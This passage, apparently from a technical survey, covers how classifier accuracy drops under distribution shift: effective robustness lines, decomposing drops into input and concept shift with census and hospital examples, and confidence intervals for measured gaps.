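Recht and colleagues used a similar transformation, the probit, and sketched how a line could arise. In their model, each image has a difficulty, which follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. The chance that a classifier gets an image right is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Averaging over all the images gives

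accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)].

The probit is the inverse of Φ, so it turns accuracy into (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill s. This holds on both test sets, so models fall on a straight line when the probit of their accuracy on one set is plotted against the probit of their accuracy on the other. For example, if σ is 1 in both sets and the average difficulty μ is 0.5 higher in the second, a model with 95% accuracy on the first set falls to 90.2% on the second, and one with 70% falls to 56.8%.

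Recht and colleagues don't present this as the true explanation. The explanation assumes that the same images are difficult for every model and that models differ only in skill. If models rely on different clues, the line can bend or disappear.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the distance from the line into a measure of its own. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and fitted a baseline to the 78 that had ordinary training. The baseline function β(x) gives the OOD accuracy they would expect from a model with ID accuracy x:

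β(x) = expit[w · logit(x) + b],

where expit turns a logit back into an accuracy, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the line. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

They illustrate the need for such a measure with two imaginary models. One falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new data, but it loses 14 points instead of 5. With the CIFAR-10 line as the baseline, their expected accuracies on the new data would be 62.5% and 79.4%, so the first model would have an effective robustness of 12.5 points and the second −3.4.

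A training method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers ID accuracy a lot and OOD accuracy a little. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, a model's OOD accuracy with the method minus its OOD accuracy without it. The two measures gave opposite results for adversarial training, which prepares a model to withstand tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image. In a test on video, where the OOD score came from the worst of several neighbouring frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for those with the ResNet-50 design, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so adversarial training had lowered their OOD accuracy.

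On ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set from Recht and colleagues, the baseline explained nearly all the variation among ordinary models (r² = 1.00). On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, r² was 0.95. Most of the models clearly above the baseline were trained on much more data, but more data didn't always help. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the baseline and the other was 0.2 points below it.

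### When a better ID score goes with a worse OOD score

Suppose a classifier can recognise birds by their shape or by the background. The shape indicates the right species in 85% of images everywhere. The background does so in 95% of ID images but only 60% of OOD images. If a classifier follows the background in some randomly chosen images and the shape in the rest, its scores depend on the mix:

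| Share of images where it follows the background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 72.5% | 17.5 |
| 100% | 95% | 60% | 35 |

Each extra point of ID accuracy now costs 2.5 points of OOD accuracy, and the best model by ID score has the largest gap.

Earlier studies had almost never found such an inverse relationship in real data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argued that those studies had tested too narrow a selection of models. They retrained the last layer of each of ten networks for the WILDS tumour task, for one to ten passes through the training data. For nearly every network, more passes slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered accuracy at the unseen hospital. They then trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed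 them to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of scores, and their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

The trend depended on which models were plotted. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the models trained the ordinary way for ten passes, the points formed a vertical line because ID accuracy was almost the same while OOD accuracy varied widely. They also found inverse relationships in four of five other datasets, this time with ordinary training methods. One was a set of research abstracts from different periods. Another, Waterbirds, is weaker evidence about real shifts because its makers deliberately reversed the link between birds and backgrounds in the test data.

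### Are benchmarks with a rising line misspecified?

Many benchmarks show a rising line despite the risk of relying on backgrounds. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that these benchmarks don't contain the shifts that would expose the problem. In the bird example, suppose the background were right in 90% of OOD images instead of 60%. Following it would still raise OOD accuracy, from 85% to as much as 90%. The line would rise, and the benchmark would reward models for relying on backgrounds, which researchers want to discourage.

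They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on such unstable clues, and show that a strong rising line shouldn't appear when these conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still have one. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs by the chest tubes doctors insert after diagnosis, so it could miss untreated patients.

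This is a strong objection to using such benchmarks to test methods for avoiding unstable clues, but a weaker one to using them to measure a shift, because users may face a shift that leaves the clues intact.

Even when models with higher ID accuracy do better on an OOD dataset as a whole, they can do worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and searched the OOD data for examples where this happened. For wildlife photographs, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 on all the OOD images but −0.77 on a selected 16% of them. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest looked more like the training images. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on all the OOD images but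 −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of them.

The two results are compatible because gains on the remaining images can outweigh losses on the selected ones. Suppose a model with one more point of ID accuracy scores half a point lower on the selected 77% of the images and 4 points higher on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy is still about half a point higher.

The search minimizes the correlation, so a low value alone would prove little. But Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and tested them on another, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had a weak one, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result either. Subset sizes varied a lot. In PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation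 contained only 6% of the images.

### Language and vision-language models

Language models also follow trends across datasets, usually measured by the loss, which is high when a model gives the actual text a low probability. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the pretraining data determine the relationship between losses on different datasets. Model size, the method of splitting text into tokens and even the architecture generally had little effect on this relationship, although the two architectures compared, Llama and Mamba, are very different. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), the ID loss predicted the loss on OOD data (computer code) better than geometric properties of the models' internal representations did.

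*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses an idea similar to effective robustness to study a single language model at several points during fine-tuning. It removes the part of each OOD score that ID performance predicts, then tests whether the remainders on different OOD datasets rise and fall together. If the predicted part were left in, two OOD scores could be correlated just because the model was getting better at the task.

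Models that process both images and text can face a trade-off like the one in the bird example. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that fine-tuning versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL on more images with misleading clues raised their accuracy on new kinds of misleading clue but lowered it on ordinary images.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) covers CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. In most tests of natural variation, adversarially trained versions of CLIP did worse than the plain version. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to artificial changes often doesn't carry over to natural ones.

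### Which data are in-distribution for a model trained on the web?

CLIP, like the pathology model PathGen-CLIP, classifies images by comparing them with short descriptions. This is called zero-shot classification when the model hasn't trained on labelled examples of the classes. Early studies reported very high effective robustness for CLIP models, but these studies used ImageNet as the ID test set, and most of the models had never trained on ImageNet.

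*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the ID test set can reverse which models look more robust. It compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test set. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the YFCC models were mostly above the line for the ImageNet models, but with a test set from YFCC, the ImageNet models were mostly above the line for the YFCC models.

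A model has an advantage on test data from its own training source, which raises its ID score and so widens its gap. A model trained on data from another source doesn't have this advantage, so its gap is smaller even if it is no better on the new data.

Shi and colleagues therefore use an ID test set from each training source. If a model scores x on one and y on the other, its expected OOD accuracy is

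β(x, y) = expit[w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b],

which is a plane instead of a line. Averaged over four OOD test sets, the effective robustness of YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images from the web, it fell from 5.96 to 0.00.

The plane also worked fairly well for downloaded models that weren't used to fit it. For CLIP models trained on LAION, the average error in predicted OOD accuracy fell from 22.6 points with the line to 2.6 with the plane. But on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, their accuracy was still 7.5 points above the plane, compared with 39.8 points above the line.

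However, a model that scores high on LAION relative to ImageNet probably trained on LAION. If training on LAION makes models more robust, controlling for the LAION score could remove that benefit along with the home advantage. The result therefore shows that the apparent advantage depends on the choice of ID data, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from web data. The correction also leaves the OOD scores unchanged, so the model with the highest accuracy on drawings is still the best choice for someone who needs to classify drawings.

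*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) kept ImageNet as the ID set and compared effective robustness with a simpler measure, OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP models trained on large web collections were the most robust by both measures, so switching formulas doesn't solve the problem of choosing the ID data.

Shi and colleagues' method requires full knowledge of the training data, which many developers keep secret. It is also unclear whether a supposedly OOD test set is still OOD for a model that has seen much of the web. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) similarly question whether recent progress in training models to work on unseen sources comes from the training methods or from the web-scale pretraining of the networks they start with.

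### A gap that changes sign

The way a model represents its inputs can even change the sign of the gap. Tommasi and colleagues trained car classifiers on PASCAL with three types of image feature and tested them on PASCAL and three other collections. The first type counts small local patterns in the image, and the other two are activations from the sixth and seventh layers of a neural network:

| Features | Average precision on PASCAL | Average on the other collections | Gap (points) | Relative drop |
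|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local patterns | 28.6 | 27.4 | 1.2 | 4.3% |
| Network, layer 6 | 25.2 | 34.0 | −8.8 | −35.1% |
| Network, layer 7 | 14.5 | 23.1 | −8.6 | −59.1% |

The classifier that used layer 7 features did worse than the one with local patterns, both on PASCAL and on average on the other collections. Its relative drop is strongly negative because its score on PASCAL was so low, which makes the layer 7 features seem to generalise best if we look only at the relative drop.

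Tommasi and colleagues attribute the low PASCAL scores to photographs that contain several objects, since an image labelled "person" may also show a car. Two of the other datasets mostly show one object per image, and the network features worked better on them. The images stayed the same throughout, so a change in the datasets can't explain why a small drop became a large rise.

### Which model should represent the shift?

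One solution is to measure every shift with the same reference model. This makes the results easy to repeat, but the choice of model can distort them. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while the scores of more accurate models rose steeply. With ResNet-50 as the reference model, the shift would look almost as severe as possible, simply because of how the images were chosen.

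Another solution is to report the range of gaps over several models, such as Fomin's 8.0 to 16.5 points for four language models. The range depends on which models are included, and one weak model can widen it. But the largest gap gives the strongest lower bound on the distance between the distributions. On CIFAR-10, the gaps ranged from about 3 to 15 points. Leaving aside sampling error and any tuning on the old test images, the smallest gap implies a total variation distance of at least 0.03, and the largest implies at least 0.15.

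A fitted line is more informative because it gives the expected gap at each level of ID accuracy. It can also reverse a comparison between two shifts. The best network on each benchmark has a gap of 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.7 on ImageNet, so the CIFAR-10 shift looks much smaller. But at an ID accuracy of 83%, about the only level that both groups of models reached, the lines predict gaps of 15.4 points for CIFAR-10 and 11.1 for ImageNet. Even this comparison is rough, because 83% is much harder to reach with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with CIFAR-10's ten.

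The line is therefore the best of the three summaries for studying the shift itself, if the models lie close to it and have similar training data. If they don't, as in the tumour task, a plot of every model's ID and OOD scores is more informative than a slope that depends on which models the researcher happened to train. A hospital that has already chosen a classifier needs only that classifier's two scores.

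## Can the drop be divided among its causes?

A hospital can use a classifier's two scores to measure how much accuracy has been lost, but not to choose a remedy, which depends on the cause. Retraining helps with some causes, while others require new measurements or corrected labels. Recht and colleagues separated the effects of tuning and chance from the distribution gap, and later methods divide that gap itself.

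### Comparing the same inputs under both distributions

Let R_P(x) be a fixed model's error rate on ID examples with input x, and R_Q(x) its error rate on OOD examples with the same input. The model makes the same prediction for x in both datasets, so if the two rates differ, the relationship between inputs and labels must have changed. But researchers can compare the rates only for inputs that occur in both. If nobody over 60 appears in the ID data, R_P is undefined for people over 60.

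Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore define a shared distribution S over inputs, whose density is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

where p and q are the input densities of the ID and OOD data. S gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets and none to inputs that are missing from either. The gap then splits into three terms:

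gap = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The subscript of E shows which distribution the inputs come from. The first bracket changes only the inputs, from P to S. The middle term keeps the inputs at S and changes only the labels, so it measures the effect of concept shift. The last bracket changes the inputs from S to Q.

Suppose a model predicts whether people have jobs, and its only input is whether a person is younger or older:

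| | Share in P | Share in S | Share in Q | Error rate under P | Error rate under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Older | 20% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 30% |

The overall error rate is 12% on P and 26% on Q, a gap of 14 points. On S it is 15% with P's labels and 20% with Q's. Moving the inputs from P to S therefore adds 3 points, switching from P's labels to Q's adds 5, and moving the inputs from S to Q adds 6.

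Real inputs may have dozens of variables, which makes their densities hard to estimate, but a dataset classifier can supply the weights. If it learns from equal numbers of ID and OOD examples, it estimates π(x) = q(x)/[p(x) + q(x)], the probability that an example with input x is OOD. Weighting each ID example by π(x) and each OOD example by 1 − π(x) makes both samples resemble S. In the example, π is 0.8 for older people and 0.2 for younger ones, so each older person in the ID data counts four times as much as each younger one. The model's weighted error rates on the two samples then estimate E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q]. (If a share α of the pooled examples is OOD, one also divides both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)).)

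### An employment model in two states

Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. It was right for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. They divided the drop as follows:

| Change | Points lost | Standard error | What a large value would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, from P to S | 0.8 | 0.7 | Reweight the training data to resemble the target |
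| Labels, with inputs from S | 6.3 | 1.0 | Look for a missing variable, or label enough target data to train a new model |
| Inputs, from S to Q | 1.4 | 0.7 | Label more examples of the kinds that were rare in training |

The terms add up to 8.4 points, consistent with the rounded accuracies. Three quarters of the drop comes from concept shift, so reweighting the West Virginia data would probably help little. A practitioner should instead look for differences between people in the two states that the data don't record.

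Cai and colleagues knew the answer because they had left out education on purpose. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. A new model trained on West Virginia data with education included was right for 70% of people in Maryland. Education also makes the model more accurate in general, so the missing variable may not account for all nine points.

They also varied the mix of ages in the training data. When it contained only people up to 25, the model lost 17.4 points on the general population, and 17.2 of them came from moving the inputs from S to Q. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented, the changes in inputs accounted for a loss of 2.0 points from P to S and 5.2 from S to Q. Reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%, although someone going by the larger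 figure would have collected new data. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. It seems safer to add them together and check separately whether the training data contain enough of the inputs in question.

### Which cause is more common in tabular data?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to census and traffic data. They report 169 pairs of sources and targets, such as two US states, with drops of more than 8 points. Concept shift caused more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, although their introduction gives the figure as 80%. They also examined seven shifts in more detail, testing 22 learning methods with 200 settings each:

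| Shift | Drop (points) | Share from concept shift | R² of the line relating ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
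| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits best in the last two rows, where changed inputs cause most of the drop. The shift in the last row is artificial. In-distribution accuracy was a poorer guide to which model would do best on the new data when there was more concept shift.

Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out so much about each person. A photograph usually contains nearly everything needed to label it, so they expect less concept shift in images unless the labels are noisy. They didn't test this. The 87% figure covers only pairs with large drops, and many of those pairs share a source. When Liu and colleagues compared the largest and smallest demographic groups in five popular tabular benchmarks, the relationship between inputs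 and labels carried over fairly well.

Gardner and colleagues found that performance gaps increased with label shift but not with their measure of concept shift. Some of what they count as concept shift may be label shift, because a new base rate also changes the probability of a label given the input. A new threshold might correct this part of the shift. The overlap could also partly explain their finding.

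### From two causes to single variables and subgroups

Knowing that concept shift caused a drop doesn't tell a hospital which variable to investigate. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) first divide the drop into parts due to shifts in baseline variables such as age and sex, in the other inputs given those variables, and in the labels given all the inputs. They then rank individual variables by how well a shift in each could explain why accuracy changed more for some people than for others. They use Shapley values, which average a variable's contribution over all the sets of other variables it could be added to. These values are shares of the variation in accuracy changes, so they don't show how many points of accuracy were lost because of each variable.

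They applied the method to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on general patients but 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because the inputs differed. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages didn't show which ones mattered. The decomposition pointed to two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and the other to mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible, since over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. With 3,750 patients per group, the confidence intervals were too wide to tell which diagnosis mattered more.

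Accuracy can also drop much more in a subgroup than it does on average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia et al., 2025) presents a framework called SHIFT, which tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than a chosen tolerance. It uses one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it, so a subgroup that did badly by chance is unlikely to be flagged. If the test finds a loss, further tests check whether a shift in only a few variables could explain it.

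Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor patients, and its performance fell by 6.1 points on average. In a subgroup with 42% of the new patients, it fell by 15.4 points. Their tests flagged the number of emergency department visits, which was defined differently in the two hospitals' data. After the researchers corrected this, they no longer found a significant loss from changed inputs in any subgroup, so part of the apparent shift was an error in preparing the data.

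However, SHIFT flags a set of variables as an explanation when a test fails to reject them, so it is more likely to flag a wrong set when there are few data.

Both teams also studied the move from Nebraska to Louisiana in the table above, each with its own models and samples. Feng and colleagues measured a drop of 18 points, mainly from concept shift, and ranked income as the most important variable. Singh and colleagues measured a drop of 13.7 points, found that both kinds of shift hurt performance, and flagged demographic variables. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Feng and colleagues treat age, sex and race as baseline variables and don't rank them against income.

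Singh and colleagues then updated their model only for the affected subgroup, which made up half the Louisiana data and had lost 19.4 points. This raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, while retraining for everyone raised it to 0.730. The confidence intervals of the two updated models overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

### What the division depends on

The choice of S can change the answer. In the example with younger and older people, concept shift accounts for 5 of the 14 points. Its share would be only 2 points if S were the same as P, because few people in P are older, and 8 if S were the same as Q. Feng and colleagues and Singh and colleagues in effect use Q, which measures how much the changed labels hurt performance on the new population. But this works only if every kind of input in Q also occurs in P. Cai and colleagues repeated their census experiments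 with other definitions of S and got mostly similar results, except with one that required an arbitrary cut-off.

Two sets of images or texts often overlap too little for any choice of S. In the earlier example, the year in the corner reveals every image's source, so a dataset classifier is always certain, all the weights are 0, and S doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues (2021) warn in *MANDOLINE* that weighting methods also struggle when inputs have many dimensions. Researchers can compare a network's internal features instead of the raw images, but then the answer depends on the network. Cai and colleagues tested two networks on the same labeled satellite images from two periods. The ordinary network lost 7.4 points, all of them from changed features. The other was trained to make the features from the two periods hard to tell apart, and it lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 came from concept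 shift.

Another approach is to train a model on each dataset and test it on the other. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) shows that this can produce false signs of concept shift, because each model must predict on inputs it never saw in training. The paper proposes measuring how much the labels help to tell the datasets apart once the inputs are known. This method divides the shift rather than the drop in performance, so the part attributed to labels may be large without reducing accuracy.

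Unmeasured variables can also look like concept shift, as education did in Maryland. Liu and colleagues found that the California income model performed worst in Puerto Rico on college-educated people in fields such as management and teaching. They suspected that language was the cause, since most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added English proficiency to the inputs, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same variable made no significant difference for South Dakota.

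It is risky to blame the model for any part of the drop that changes in the inputs don't explain. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) does this for models that predict loan defaults. It tests for changes in the mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes the remainder to model degradation. That remainder could also come from a missing variable or a new way of recording defaults.

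Label noise is even harder to separate from a real change. Suppose a tumour classifier errs on 10% of samples at two hospitals, but the second hospital records the wrong label for a random 10% of its samples. The measured error rate there is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, and the method assigns all 8 points to concept shift. A real change in how tumours relate to images could produce the same inputs and recorded labels, so no decomposition of these data can tell the two apart. To do that, experts would have to relabel some of the samples.

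All these divisions of a drop apply to fixed-model gaps. For two models evaluated on the same test set, *TRACE* (2026) gives an upper bound on the difference in their risks, assuming covariate shift. The bound combines how much the models' outputs differ, how far the inputs shifted and how well each model generalises from its training sample. Because it is an upper bound, its parts can add up to more than the actual difference.

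### Causes known by construction

Researchers can avoid the problem of attributing a drop to its causes by creating the shift themselves. Pohjonen and colleagues did this by altering images of prostate tissue. They contrast their method with testing on external datasets, which can show that a model fails but not why.

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) does the same with training data, changing the class proportions and adding noise to the inputs independently. Changing the proportions lowered accuracy on the original test set by less than 0.3 points on average. Moderate noise lowered it by about 2 points, and stronger noise caused severe failures. The paper concludes that shifts in class proportions are benign and covariate shift is catastrophic, but the two kinds of change have no common scale, so we can't tell whether they were equally large.

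An artificial shift also can't show how much of a real drop has the same cause. A model may be sensitive to brightness and still fail at a new hospital for some other reason. The best evidence about real drops comes from changing one suspected cause in the real data and scoring the model again, as researchers did with education, English proficiency and number of emergency visits. A hospital that suspects its scanner is causing the drop could rescan some of its slides on the type of scanner used for the training data. Any improvement in accuracy beyond chance would be due to the scanner.

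## How uncertain is a measured gap?

We need a confidence interval around a drop to tell whether it is larger than chance would produce. If we repeated a study many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval's width depends on whether repeating the study means drawing new test examples, recruiting new patients, retraining the model or moving to another hospital.

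### Two separate test sets

In a fixed-model comparison, the ID and OOD examples are usually separate samples, so their random errors are independent. If the model scores p₁ on n₁ ID examples and p₂ on n₂ OOD examples, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

and the 95% interval is the gap ± 1.96 × SE.

Recht and colleagues give an interval for each accuracy but not for the gap. Their best ImageNet network scored 82.9% on 50,000 old images and 72.2% on 10,000 new ones. The formula gives a gap of 10.7 ± 0.9 points. Almost 90% of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the smaller new set, so more old images would hardly narrow the interval. If tuning hadn't inflated the old score, the low end of the interval would support a total variation distance of at least 0.098.

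The same formula gives a very different result for deepset, one of the prompt datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie*. A classifier trained with other deepset examples was right on 80.2% of 116 prompts, and one trained without deepset was right on 77.7% of a different pool of 546. The paper reports the 2.5-point gap without an interval. The formula gives a margin of ±8.0 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −5.5 to 10.5, and we can't distinguish it from zero. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,200 prompts in each pool.

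### Small test sets and scores near 100%

The formula assumes that the errors in the two accuracies follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small test sets or accuracies close to 0 or 100%. If a model gets all 20 test examples right, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% ± 0, even though the model could still get other examples wrong.

Two standard alternatives avoid this. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval excludes only accuracies that would make the observed result very unlikely. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 83% to 100%. The Wilson score interval still uses a bell curve, but its standard error is calculated from each candidate accuracy instead of the measured one. For the same result, it runs from 84% to 100%.

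In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared these methods on simulated test sets of 3 to 100 examples. Even with 100 examples, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was close to 95% for Wilson intervals, while exact intervals were wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is therefore a good default below a few hundred examples, and the exact interval is suitable when coverage must never fall below 95%.

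A method by Newcombe combines the Wilson intervals of the two accuracies into an interval for the gap. On deepset, this interval runs from −6.3 to 9.7 points, so the conclusion is the same.

F1 needs a different method because it isn't an average over examples. Bowyer and colleagues start from the counts of true and false positives and negatives, simulate many sets of underlying rates that could have produced them, and calculate F1 for each set. The middle 95% of these scores is the interval. Subtracting one test set's simulated scores from the other's gives an interval for the gap. The more common bootstrap, which recalculates a score on random resamples of the test set, gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets.

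### Two models on the same test set

In a fixed-test comparison, the two scores share their examples, so a test set that happens to be easy raises both. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 examples:

| | Model without target data right | Model without target data wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model with target data right | 820 | 80 |
| Model with target data wrong | 20 | 80 |

The accuracies are 90% and 84%. If b examples are right only under the first model and c only under the second, then

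gap = (b − c)/n and SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

With b = 80, c = 20 and n = 1,000, the gap is 6.0 ± 1.9 points. The formula for separate test sets would give ± 2.9, because it doesn't account for the 900 examples on which the models agree. Getting the same precision without pairing would take more than twice as many examples.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two language models answer the same questions, because many of the same questions are usually hard for both. But a reader who knows only the two accuracies can't calculate a paired interval, so researchers should publish per-example results. Pairing can also help in a fixed-model comparison if the researchers made the OOD set by altering the ID images, because each altered image can then be paired with its original.

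### Examples that come in clusters

Both formulas assume that each example is an independent draw. But 20 slides from one patient may be easy or hard together, and then they contain less information than slides from 20 patients. To allow for this, one can add up the differences between each score and the average score within every cluster, then square these totals:

clustered SE = (1/n) √[Σ over clusters of (Σ within the cluster of (score − average score))²].

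If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, their deviations from the mean tend to cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If the scores rise and fall together, the deviations add up and the standard error is larger. With clusters of equal size m and a correlation of ρ between scores in the same cluster, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 slides per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so 1,000 slides give about as much precision as 150 independent ones.

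Miller calculated clustered standard errors for real language models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

The tumour task in WILDS is an extreme case. Its test hospital supplies 85,054 image patches, for which the ordinary formula gives a margin of 0.3 points, but the patches come from just ten slides. The clustered formula isn't reliable with so few clusters either. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals were too narrow on small test sets.

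### Few datasets, many examples

Prompts are also clustered by dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* gives an interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for its pooled LODO AUC. The interval is this narrow because it is calculated from 105,034 prompts, but they come from only 17 datasets.

The accuracy gaps for the six datasets with official test parts show why this matters. The margins below come from the formula for separate test sets:

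| Held-out dataset | Gap (points) | Margin from sampling prompts |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 25.4 | ± 1.0 |
| mosscap | 20.1 | ± 0.8 |
| qualifire | 18.0 | ± 1.3 |
| enron | 16.6 | ± 0.8 |
| deepset | 2.5 | ± 8.0 |
| safeguard | 1.2 | ± 0.7 |

Most of the gaps are precise, but they differ from one another by far more than their margins of error. Collecting more prompts from the same datasets wouldn't reduce that variation. If we treat the six gaps as the sample, their mean is 14.0 points and their standard deviation is 9.9, so the standard error of the mean is 9.9/√6 = 4.0. With only six values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of 1.96, which gives 14.0 ± 10.3.

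A company about to use the classifier on one new source faces even more uncertainty, because a single gap varies more than an average. The margin for one new gap is 2.57 × 9.9 × √(1 + 1/6), or about 27 points. Each interval is correct for a different question:

| Question | Interval |
|---|---|
| What would the pooled AUC be with other prompts from the same 17 datasets? | 0.911 to 0.915 |
| What is the average accuracy gap over many datasets like these six? | 14.0 ± 10.3 points |
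| What will the accuracy gap be on one more such dataset? | 14 ± 27 points |

The last two intervals are rough. They assume that the six datasets' gaps are a random sample from a bell curve, but these datasets are the ones with official test parts, and their gaps form two groups, one near 20 points and one near zero. The models tested on them also share most of their training data. The intervals are still more useful to the company than a precise interval that answers the wrong question. With only two datasets, the multiplier would be 12.7, and with a single held-out hospital, variation between hospitals can't be measured.

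### Moving people between folds

The choice of people to test on can matter as much as the choice of dataset. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured how much a score changes when only the assignment of people to folds changes. The task was to recognise 12 facial action units (small muscle movements such as lowering the brow) in the face dataset BP4D+. They randomly divided the people into three folds four times, each time training on two folds and testing on the third. They kept the network design, training settings and decision threshold the same.

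For each movement, they multiplied the standard deviation of the fold scores by 1.96 to get a 95% margin. The results for a standard network, ResNet-50, include:

| Movement | Lowest and highest base rate in a fold | Margin in F1 | Margin in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper lip | 61.5%, 68.6% | ± 0.020 | ± 0.023 |
| Tightening the eyelids | 60.3%, 72.1% | ± 0.024 | ± 0.011 |
| Raising the inner brow | 6.5%, 12.2% | ± 0.111 | ± 0.038 |
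| Lowering the brow | 2.8%, 8.7% | ± 0.116 | ± 0.058 |
| Pressing the lips together | 2.6%, 5.5% | ± 0.156 | ± 0.068 |
| Average of all 12 | | ± 0.065 | ± 0.034 |

F1 varied more than AUC for ten of the 12 movements, and nearly three times as much for raising the inner brow. This is partly because F1, unlike AUC, depends on the base rate. Keeping each person in one fold doesn't keep the classes balanced, and one fold can have three times as many examples of a rare movement as another. For pressing the lips together, F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.32, so it could differ by 0.2 between two random parts of one dataset without any distribution shift.

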